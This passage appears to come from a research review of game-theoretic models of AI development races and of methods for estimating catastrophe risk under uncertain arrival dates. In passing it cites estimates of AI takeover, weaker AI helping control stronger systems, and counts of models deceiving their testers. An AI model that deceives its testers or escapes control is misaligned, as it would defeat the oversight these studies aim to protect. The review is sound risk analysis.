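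The model has no arrival date, but $\sigma$ could be used to include one. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, evenly matched countries can sustain a pause once $C$ reaches 0.8, and each pauses whatever the other does once $C$ reaches 2.2. If the technology is more uncertain when it is far off, a pause would be easier to agree on early than shortly before arrival. A long wait could also let the follower catch up, which would make trust matter more.

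The model's results depend on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is growing stronger, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023, but none of this evidence measures $C$. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled a similar choice faced by states and concluded that incentives would continue to favour faster development.

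The definition of a pause also makes a moratorium look easier than it would be. A country that pauses can still win the race, with no risk, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a halt. Each country also chooses only once, so neither can restart when it sees the other cheating. Roussel and his co-authors expect that if the game unfolded over time, pausing would make sense until a further gain in safety was worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

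## Adding rivals who respond to each other over time

Developers who can watch each other can slow down on condition that their rivals do too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh have built two models to find out when restraint can last without enforcement.

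### Racing and pacing

In their more recent model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which they can change at any time. A firm gains one unit of capability from a year at full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed $g$ between 0 and 1 units per year. The gap between the leading firm's capability $A$ and the threshold $X$ is $D = A - X$.

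There is no danger while the gap is zero or negative. When it is positive, both firms face a hazard rate $\lambda(D)$, which stays the same or rises as the gap widens. This is state risk, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms don't count any other harm. Until then, firm $i$ earns

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}.$$

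Each firm's own progress raises its profit at rate $\alpha$, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate $\beta$. If both firms develop at full speed, their profits grow at rate $\alpha - \beta$.

Racing means developing at full speed in every situation. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold both develop at speed $g$, so they stay at the threshold. If they are level with each other but slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up. If one firm has fallen behind, it develops at full speed to catch up, while the leader picks the best moment to stop and wait for the other firm.

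The simplest case has a constant hazard rate $\lambda$ whenever the gap is positive. Starting level with the threshold, two pacing firms have profits that grow at $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and face no danger. Two racing firms have profits that grow at $\alpha-\beta$ but may lose everything at rate $\lambda$. With a discount rate of $r$, each firm's total discounted profit is

$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r + \lambda - (\alpha-\beta)}.$$

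Pacing is worth at least as much when its denominator is no larger, which means

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

The left side is the danger the firms avoid by slowing down together, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and net growth is 20 percent a year, the cutoff for the hazard rate is 10 percent a year. At 9 percent, the firms race, and the chance of disaster within ten years is 59 percent. They accept this risk because, in the model, a disaster makes them lose only their own profits.

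Below this cutoff, no equilibrium keeps both firms pacing forever, because either of them can do better by racing whatever the other does. Above it, pacing can last, but racing may be able to last too. Suppose a firm is ahead and its rival will race no matter what. By slowing to the speed of the threshold, the leader avoids the hazard $\lambda$ but gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ of its own growth, and it gains nothing from the rival, who doesn't slow down in return. Slowing down pays only if

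$$\lambda > (1-g)\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, which give the same net growth of 20 percent, this cutoff is 25 percent a year. The firms therefore race at hazard rates below 10 percent and can settle into either pattern between 10 and 25 percent. Above 25 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium, but always racing no longer is.

In the middle range, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with different numbers in which a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. If the leader keeps to the threshold until its rival draws level and then races, it earns 0.3396 for each unit of its present profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That 1.5 percent loss is enough to keep a profit-maximising firm in a race that both firms would prefer to avoid.

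If the firms can base their decisions on the whole history of the race, and if $r + \lambda$ is below $\alpha$, they can both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Firms that cooperate may therefore still take some risk.

### Starting too far ahead of safety

The model has no arrival date, but the starting gap represents preparation time. If safety starts half a unit ahead and rises at half the maximum speed, both firms can race for a year before there is any danger. With a hazard rate of 5 percent, they keep racing after that, so the safe year lowers the ten-year risk only from 39 to 36 percent.

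Extra preparation can do much more when it decides whether the firms pause. Suppose they are level with each other but above the threshold, which will take $w$ years to catch up. Pausing and then pacing is worth

$$\frac{1-e^{-(r+\lambda)w}}{r+\lambda} + \frac{e^{-(r+\lambda)w}}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},$$

because the firms earn constant profits during a dangerous wait and then growing profits in safety. A long enough wait makes this worth less than racing. With a hazard rate of 15 percent and a discount rate of 30 percent, the longest wait they will accept is about 12 months. (The discount rate has to be this high because the model requires it to exceed net profit growth.)

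If two firms start 0.45 units above the threshold, they pause for 11 months, run a 13 percent risk of catastrophe, and are safe afterwards. If they start 0.55 units above it, they race forever, and the ten-year risk is 78 percent. At half the maximum speed, safety research takes about ten weeks to cover the difference between those two starting points. This assumes that the firms pace whenever pacing can last. If they have settled into racing, those ten weeks of research make little difference.

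### Hidden capabilities

Firms usually have stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag of $L$ years between building a system and deploying it. The system earns profits and creates danger only after deployment, which is also when the rival learns about it. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival reacts. Between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough.

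The table applies their formulas to the same inputs.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Ten-year risk if both race | What can last | Longest wait that level firms accept | Longest lag at which pacing lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 39% | Racing | None | None |
| 12% | 70% | Either | 5 months | 8 months |
| 15% | 78% | Either | 12 months | 22 months |
| 20% | 86% | Either | 19 months | 55 months |
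| 30% | 95% | Pacing | 28 months | Any |

Just above the lower cutoff, a few months of secrecy are enough to make pacing collapse. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the lag, which would be a reason for Amodei's proposal even if the evaluators didn't make any system safer. But in this version of the model, both firms racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

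### Faster safety research

Faster safety research favours pacing because pacing then gives up less growth. With a constant hazard rate, both cutoffs contain the factor $1-g$, so they approach zero as $g$ approaches 1. For any positive hazard rate, racing therefore stops being an equilibrium once $g$ is close enough to 1.

This changes if the hazard rate grows in proportion to the gap, $\lambda = \kappa D$. Faster safety research then also makes racing less dangerous, because the gap between capability and safety grows more slowly. The table gives the lower and upper cutoffs for both kinds of hazard. The slope $\kappa$ is how many percentage points the yearly hazard rate rises for each unit of capability above the threshold.

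| Speed of safety research | Constant hazard rate: cutoffs | Proportional hazard: cutoffs for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% and 25% | 5.3 and 25 points |
| 0.9 | 2% and 5% | 2.7 and 9.3 points |
| Approaching 1 | 0% and 0% | 2 and 5 points |

If the slope is 4 points, for example, faster safety research can make pacing possible, but it can't rule out racing, however close $g$ gets to 1. Fudenberg and Koh emphasise this result, which depends on the hazard being close to zero just above the threshold. If even a slightly unsafe system is seriously dangerous, we should expect faster safety research to do more.

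### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, danger comes only from developing new systems, and a firm that stops can never restart. Once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits from the systems they have built, with no further risk. The hazard rate depends on the more advanced firm's technology, so a firm can't reduce the danger while its rival is ahead and still developing new systems.

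Fudenberg and Koh show that when each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point where the hazard rate reaches the growth in profit that a firm would get by moving ahead alone. A firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. With the profit formula from the threshold model, that point is where $\lambda = \alpha$. Two firms maximising their joint profit would stop earlier, where $\lambda = \alpha - \beta$.

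Suppose the hazard rate rises by 5 percentage points for each year of development. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the competing firms stop after 10 years, when the total risk has reached 92 percent. Firms maximising joint profit would stop after 4 years, with a total risk of 33 percent. If the hazard rate rose twice as fast, the competitors would stop after 5 years, with a total risk of 71 percent. In this example, the more dangerous technology leads to a lower total risk under competition because the firms stop much sooner.

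Whether the firms stop before disaster depends on how quickly and reliably each learns that the other has stopped. If they learn too slowly, it is an equilibrium for both to race until disaster, because stopping alone achieves nothing until the rival finds out. With faster monitoring, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, though each would prefer to stop second.

Fudenberg and Koh also model trust by letting each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. If that suspicion is strong, all equilibria end in disaster, but if it is weak, two rational firms almost never race forever. At intermediate levels, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a firm that expects to learn its rival's decision quickly has more reason to wait for that news before stopping.

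### A shared disaster that drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. Two countries compete to deploy AGI worth $V$, and deployment costs $I$. The system is safe with probability $\pi$, which rises with the time spent on safety research, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each country $D$. If the first to deploy takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

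$$\text{leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected cost of disaster is the same in both, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever $V > I/\pi$, however large $D$ is. Deployment is worth more than nothing to the leader only when

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. With $I = 1$, $\pi = 0.8$ and $D = 20$, it runs from 1.25 to 6.25. At $V = 5$, the leader expects to lose 1 and the follower expects to lose 4, so both countries try to deploy first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Raising $D$ to 100 moves the upper end of the region to 26.25, but the race still starts at 1.25.

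More preparation time helps in this model by raising $\pi$. Raising $\pi$ from 0.8 to 0.95 narrows the region to between 1.05 and 2.11, but it also slightly lowers the value at which a country is willing to deploy first. A country that believes it is safer than its rival is even more willing to deploy. If it puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, then with $D = 20$ it will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing, and a larger disaster makes it more willing.

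Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back keeps the status quo. He also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. He says the results differ because they study the choice before a race begins, while he studies a race already under way. But the disaster cancels out because the follower's payoff assumes that the other country deploys immediately, not simply because the race is under way.

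He proposes two ways to change the payoffs. The first requires the leader to post collateral, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. To match what would be best for both countries, the collateral would have to be twice one country's loss from the disaster, which he admits is impossible for a global catastrophe. The second guarantees the follower a share of the prize, which would have to be about 44 percent in the example.

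### Waiting in order to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), lets states choose a weaker and safer system, an option neither country has in Tan's model. Two states start with different levels of knowledge, and each has some chance of learning more in every period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level of knowledge, a state can deploy without any risk of disaster and win.

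A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race lowers it by $e$, the enmity between the states, which is always below 1. Enmity encourages risk-taking here, as it does in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, and more of it never makes the race safer. But when the technology becomes safer, the states may take more risks.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version causes a disaster 5 percent of the time, and one state starts a level ahead. Where several equilibria exist, the paper uses the safest. Applying the model's rules to these inputs gives the following risks.

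| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Always use the most powerful version | 6% |
| 16% | Always use the most powerful version | 17% |
| 19% | The state behind waits, the leader uses a weaker version, and both use the most powerful one if they draw level | 10% |
| 25% | Both wait, and use a weaker version if they draw level | 4% |

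Research that cut the risk of the most powerful version from 25 to 16 percent would therefore more than quadruple the chance of disaster. Even a cut to 6 percent would leave the race more dangerous than before. Safety research reliably helps only when the states are already using their most powerful versions.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. A state that is far behind gives up, and a state that is level can settle for a weaker version of the technology. The most dangerous state is slightly behind, sees defeat as a calamity and could still win with a weaker technology. If it catches up, it becomes more careful. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

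### The size of the incentive to race

Gan's racing paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the incentive, although its labs fix their research shares in advance and so don't respond to one another. Three racing labs accept another month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by about 8.3 percent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of that threshold. Each lab also ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds, so it needs three times as large a cut to offset discounting, which adds 0.50 points. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5. The contest's share is so large mostly because Gan set its strength to reproduce the assumed 18-month takeoff, which the other two parts are too small to explain.

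He also removes the forces one at a time to see how much risk each accounts for.

| What drives the three labs | Research share | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| All the forces | 50% | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the labs already account for all the hazard they create eliminates only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed, so the two effects multiply. When Gan starts from a full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent.

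Open publication would remove both forces in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger at a shared frontier. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, labs keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Whether more danger restrains a race

The models give different answers because they differ about what happens to the danger when one developer holds back.

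| Model | Effect of greater danger | Effect of one developer holding back |
|---|---|---|
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Pacing can last, and eventually racing can't | Lowers the danger if the developer is in front |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Firms stop sooner if they can see each other stop | Ends the danger once the rival stops too |
| Tan | None on the decision to deploy first | None, because the rival deploys |
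| Stafford and colleagues | States wait or use weaker versions | Avoids that state's own accidents |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Labs slow down if delay reduces the danger | Reduces that lab's part of the danger |

The condition in the last row matters. If safety research is a quarter less productive than in Gan's baseline, the full-speed risk rises from 75 to 86 percent, yet the labs speed up to the maximum research share of 95 percent and face a risk of 89 percent. They have less reason to delay because delay now protects them less, and danger that research can't reduce gives them little reason to slow down.

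A small change to Tan's model shows how much depends on the rival's response. Suppose that when one country waits, the other also waits with probability $q$ and otherwise deploys immediately, and that if both wait, neither gains or loses anything. Deploying is then better than waiting only if

$$V > \frac{I + q(1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With $I = 1$ and $\pi = 0.8$ as before, the prize has to be worth at least the following before a country deploys.

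| Chance that the rival waits too | Disaster costs 20 | Disaster costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 13.75 |
| 100% | 6.25 | 26.25 |

The top row is Tan's result, in which the size of the disaster makes no difference. The bottom row is the nuclear case. With even a 25 percent chance that the rival will wait, the worse disaster triples the value at which a country deploys. A modeller who wants to know whether frightening evidence about AI would slow a race therefore needs an estimate of $q$, which is not measured in any of these models.

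That chance probably changes as the arrival date approaches. Tan expects good monitoring to calm a race while neither side is close to deployment, but to set off a sprint near the end, when the country that is behind can see it is about to lose. If he is right, rivals will find it easier to agree on an early slowdown than on the late pause that Bostrom considers more valuable.

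## Setting the numbers and testing sensitivity to the arrival date

A model of risk and preparation time needs an estimate of the risk at some reference date, a forecast of the arrival date, and a value for safety productivity. Published estimates of the risk and the date vary widely, and nobody has measured safety productivity.

### Estimates of the risk

Risk estimates range from 5 to 75 percent, but they describe different events over different periods. Gan adopts the highest figure and also reports the lower ones, which come from the forecasting group Samotsvety and from surveys of AI researchers.

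| Source | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 5% to 10% (medians) | Existential catastrophe from AI |
| Toby Ord | 10% | AI catastrophe this century, allowing for efforts to prevent it |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 |
| McAleese | 50% | Catastrophe if superintelligence had appeared in 2022 |
| AI Futures Project | 75% | AI takeover during an 18-month takeoff at full speed |
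| AI Futures Project | 40% | The same, with a cap on monthly risk |

Only McAleese and the AI Futures Project also estimate how much extra time would help, and neither presents the estimate as a finding. The AI Futures Project gives its two figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is.

The number of percentage points by which a delay lowers the risk depends largely on the starting estimate. A year of delay that lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent removes 63 percent of the cumulative hazard. If a year removes the same proportion from a lower hazard, it takes a 25 percent risk to 10 percent, a 10 percent risk to 3.8 percent and a 5 percent risk to 1.9 percent. The same year therefore lowers the risk by 35 points from a starting estimate of 75 percent, but by about 3 points from 5 percent.

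Some results don't depend on the starting estimate. When Gan reruns his scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent, the least productive safety research that a regulator can tolerate stays the same, because he lowers the risk ceiling in proportion to the hazard. If the ceiling stayed at 4.92 percent a month, a lab would need about 6 months of full-time safety research to satisfy it at a full-speed risk of 10 percent, compared with 17 months at 75 percent.

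The AI Futures Project would take a weighted average of the outside assessors' risk estimates, and it warns that companies would press the assessors to call their systems safe. The result also depends on the averaging method. If one assessor says 5 percent and another says 75 percent, averaging the probabilities gives 40 percent, averaging the cumulative hazards gives 51 percent, and taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 28 percent.

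The average probability is the right choice if one assessor is correct and nobody knows which, but the modeller should apply the delay to each estimate before averaging. If a one-year delay lowers one estimate from 75 to 40 percent and another from 5 to 1.9 percent, the new average is 21 percent. Applying the same delay to the original average of 40 percent gives 17 percent.

### Forecasts of the arrival date

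Arrival forecasts changed substantially during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that fully automates software engineering had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The change came partly from new test results and partly from a change of judgment. He had thought such an AI would need to complete coding tasks that take a person three years, with an 80 percent success rate, but he lowered this to one year after seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

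In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened slightly. They had also begun to use how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn as evidence, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation.

Less than three months later, the forecast jumped. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers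 alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that an AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028.

The team used several methods to date the superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
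| Extending the growth in research speed-up per unit of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and say their modelling may contain errors, but they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. Most of the methods ignore further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier. The methods also share evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement among five independent forecasts would be.

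Others writing about the same evidence are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks an AI takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months.

Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts of this kind extrapolate from tidy tests, while real work is messier. He says the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable detail. METR's estimate is about Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

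Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* gives a far wider range, with a median date of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 percent chance that it will take between 3 and 100 years. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

A modeller who borrows one of these forecasts has to check which event it predicts. In Gan's model, the takeoff period starts with an AI that automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts, so using a forecast of one event as the date of the other shifts the model by the length of the takeoff. The November forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it suits Bostrom's $T_{\text{agi}}$, to which a modeller then adds a pause. Using a forecast that already allows for the chance of a pause would count the pause twice.

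### The missing measure of safety productivity

No measurement links a month of safety research to a reduction in the hazard rate. A lab can count how often a model deceives its testers before and after a change in training, but nobody knows how that count relates to the chance of losing control of a much stronger system. Amodei thinks a month of safety research now achieves much more than it used to, because researchers have better models to work with. Gan treats this as a reason for optimism, but not as a number a regulator could use.

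Published guesses of how much safety knowledge grows in a year differ by a factor of about 36. McAleese assumes that a year of work lowers the risk from 50 to 49 percent, which is a gain of 0.029 on Gan's measure of safety knowledge. Gan's fitted productivity adds 0.086 a month, or 1.03 a year. Some of the difference is reasonable, because Gan's researchers work during the takeoff period with an AI that already writes all the code. But Gan derived his number from the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures of 75 and 40 percent, so it is no better founded than McAleese's.

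The 2026 evidence of faster research bears on this only indirectly, because METR's estimate is about AI progress in general, and safety research may have sped up by more or less. Suppose the remaining work to reach powerful AI would take ten years at the old pace, and so 5.9 years at 1.7 times that pace. Suppose also that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current value with each year of research at the old pace, so that ten years would bring it down to 17 percent. If safety research speeds up just as much, it produces ten years' worth of results in 5.9 years, and the risk at arrival is still 17 percent. If it doesn't speed up at all, the risk at arrival is 27 percent.

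### Moving the date alone

The first sensitivity test changes only the arrival date. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by a tenth of its current value, it is 29.5 percent for arrival in five years and 17.4 percent for arrival in ten. The extra five years reduce the risk by 12.1 percentage points, or 41 percent of the five-year risk.

How much a disagreement about dates matters depends on how productive preparation is. Using different forecasting methods, Lifland and colleagues obtained dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, about 3 to 19 months after they published. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth a year, it is 49 percent at the early date and 42 percent at the late one. At Gan's fitted productivity, the same starting risk falls to 41 percent by the early date and 13 percent by the late one.

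### Holding hazards fixed or rescaling them

A modeller can accidentally make the date irrelevant by refitting the model after moving it. Suppose that research adds 0.1 a year to safety knowledge, and that the modeller believes the risk is 50 percent if AI arrives in ten years. The cumulative hazard at arrival is 0.693, so without any research it would have been

$$0.693 \times e^{0.1 \times 10} = 1.88,$$

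which is an 85 percent risk. If AI arrives in five years and the underlying danger stays the same, the cumulative hazard is $1.88 \times e^{-0.5} = 1.14$ and the risk is 68 percent.

A modeller who started from 50 percent may want to adjust the danger so that the model gives that figure again, which would remove the earlier date's effect on the headline risk. The refitted model puts the risk without any research at 68 percent instead of 85, so the adjustment offsets the lost preparation time by assuming that AI itself is less dangerous.

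In this formula, halving research productivity has the same effect as halving the time, so the risk at ten years rises to 68 percent if the hazards stay fixed and remains at 50 percent if the modeller rescales them.

Gan uses both conventions and labels each result with the one he used. He holds hazards fixed to test whether a regulator can keep its promises when research turns out worse than hoped. He rescales them to 75 percent when he compares rules across different versions of the safety technology, so that each version matches the same overall judgment of the danger. Rescaling is reasonable for that purpose, since he is comparing policies and the overall judgment is an input. In a test of the arrival date, rescaling removes the effect that the test is supposed to find.

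People can make this mistake without a model. Someone might estimate a 50 percent risk when they expect powerful AI in 2029, then give the same estimate after changing the expected date to 2027. These estimates are consistent only if the person thinks that the two lost years of preparation don't matter or that AI is less dangerous than they used to believe. They may have forgotten to update the number.

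### Changing the form and adding rivals

The next test repeats the comparison with a different functional form, which the modeller should fit to the same judgments. The example so far uses two judgments, that the risk is 50 percent now and that it would be 45 percent after one more year. The first five rows of the table fit different curves to these judgments. The last three rows keep the original curve and add rivals.

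| Version | Arrival in 5 years | Arrival in 10 years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional decline | 29.5% | 17.4% | −12.1 points |
| Hazard scaling | 28.2% | 14.6% | −13.6 |
| S-curve | 26.8% | 11.9% | −15.0 |
| Straight line | 25.0% | 0% | −25.0 |
| Floor of 20% | 32.1% | 24.9% | −7.2 |
| Rivals undo a quarter of the gain | 29.5% | 20.5% | −9.1 |
| Three labs become five by the later date | 29.5% | 27.3% | −2.2 |
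| Three labs become six by the later date | 29.5% | 31.8% | +2.3 |

The two judgments are only a year apart, so each curve extrapolates far beyond them. The three intermediate forms (proportional decline, hazard scaling and the S-curve) give estimates of the value of the extra five years that are within 3 points of each other. The estimates from the line and the floor differ by more, and the evidence doesn't rule out a floor.

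The figure of a quarter comes from Gan's racing model, in which labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up. The last two rows assume that each lab adds as much hazard as any other. Under that assumption, five extra years of research reduce the total hazard only if fewer than six labs are racing by the end of them, because about 5.5 labs in ten years would pose the same hazard as three labs in five years.

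An even simpler calculation can't capture rivals who decide whether to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's threshold model, extra preparation has little effect until there is enough to make both firms stop, at which point the effect is very large. A modeller who includes such rivals should test many closely spaced dates, because testing only two could easily miss the point where behaviour changes.

### Averaging over a range of dates

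Since nobody knows the arrival date, the final test replaces it with a probability distribution. The overall risk is the average of the risks at each date, weighted by the probability of the date:

$$\bar P = \int P(T)\,p(T)\,dT.$$

The common shortcut of calculating the risk at the average arrival date can understate the average risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or in 20, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The risk is 40.5 percent if AI arrives in 2 years and 6.1 percent if it arrives in 20, which averages to 23 percent. The risk at the average date, 11 years away, is 16 percent.

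Calculating risk from the average arrival date gives too low an answer because early arrival adds more risk than late arrival removes. If arrival were certain to happen in about 7 years, the risk would be the same 23 percent. Using the average date also underestimates the benefit of delay. Postponing both possible dates by a year lowers the average risk by 2.3 percentage points, but the calculation from the average date gives a reduction of only 1.6.

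The error goes the other way where the risk curve bends downwards, as an S-curve does when the risk is very high. Suppose the risk is 98 percent now, 92 percent in a year and 71 percent in two years. Equal odds of arrival now or in two years then give an average risk of 84.5 percent, while the risk at the average date of one year is 92 percent. If the risk falls in a straight line, the two calculations agree as long as the line doesn't reach zero.

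The error grows as the distribution widens. Three dates can approximate Ord's forecast: 3 years with a probability of 30 percent, 12 years with 40 percent and 100 years with 30 percent. The average risk in the example is then 16.6 percent. Using only the median date, 12 years, gives 14.1 percent, and using only the mean date, almost 36 years, gives 1.2 percent. The 30 percent chance of arrival in 100 years pushes the mean date much later without making an early arrival any safer. About two thirds of the average risk comes from the 3-year case.

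Ord argues that everyone should have a wide distribution over arrival dates. Informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range would have to assume most of their peers are wrong, and individual experts are unsure too. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for an AI at the level of top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks most people who hear such a forecast summarized as "four years" take it to mean three to five.

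The forecasts of 2026 partly support Ord. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, yet Lifland and colleagues think it was. A model's distribution covers uncertainty about its inputs but often leaves out the possibility that the model itself is wrong, so a modeller should widen the simulated distribution. But new evidence can justify a narrower forecast than Ord's, which predates METR's report.

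### Premises that depend on the same date

Many risk estimates multiply several probabilities. For example, the chance of a catastrophe might be the chance that developers fail to make a system safe multiplied by the chance that they deploy it anyway. If both depend on the arrival date, multiplying their averages gives the wrong answer.

Suppose each has a probability of 0.8 if AI arrives early and 0.2 if it arrives late, and that the two dates are equally likely. Each probability averages 0.5, and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. But the chance that both happen is $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ in the early case and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ in the late case, an average of 0.34. The difference is the covariance of the two probabilities:

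$$E[AB] = E[A]\,E[B] + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B), \qquad 0.34 = 0.25 + 0.09.$$

Adding a third premise of the same kind increases the error. The true probability is then 0.26, but the product of the averages is 0.125. If one of two premises becomes more likely with time while the other becomes less likely, the product of the averages is too high instead of too low. For example, if the first premise falls from 0.8 at the early date to 0.2 at the late date while the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the true probability is 0.16 at both dates, but the product of the averages is again 0.25.

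Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, uses the right procedure. Two researchers estimated how good the future would be if AI doesn't take over, for three possible dates of fully automated AI research. For each date, each researcher guessed four probabilities and multiplied them together. The table gives one researcher's guesses.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
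|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Putting people with good enough values in charge | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

The note gives 14 percent for all four in 2045, but its factors multiply to 16 percent. The other researcher's results are 4.4, 6.8 and 4.3 percent. The two researchers' estimates differ by a factor of roughly four, but both prefer 2035 to the other dates. On short timelines they worry most about a small group seizing power, and on long ones about the growing influence of authoritarian governments.

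If the three dates are equally likely, averaging the products gives 21.4 percent and multiplying the averages gives 21.1 percent. The results are close because the guesses don't vary much between dates. Multiplying the averages can give a badly wrong result when the guesses vary a lot, as they do in the example with 0.8 and 0.2.

Forethought also judges that an AI takeover is less likely on longer timelines, though the note doesn't give a probability. The researchers expect that more people will have worked on safety by then, that more knowledge will be available, and that takeoff will be slower. A slower takeoff would give institutions time to react and weaker AI systems time to help control stronger ones. Their main reason for doubt is that current systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, while a later kind of AI may not be.

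Because arrival date and takeoff speed are linked, a modeller who moves arrival from 2027 to 2045 in the first sensitivity test but keeps an 18-month takeoff leaves out part of what the researchers expect to change. Ord adds that by 2035 there may be different leading companies, a different kind of AI, a stronger Chinese chip industry and much stronger public opinion about AI. Moving the date alone is still useful because it isolates the effect of the date, but the full effect of a later arrival includes all of these changes.

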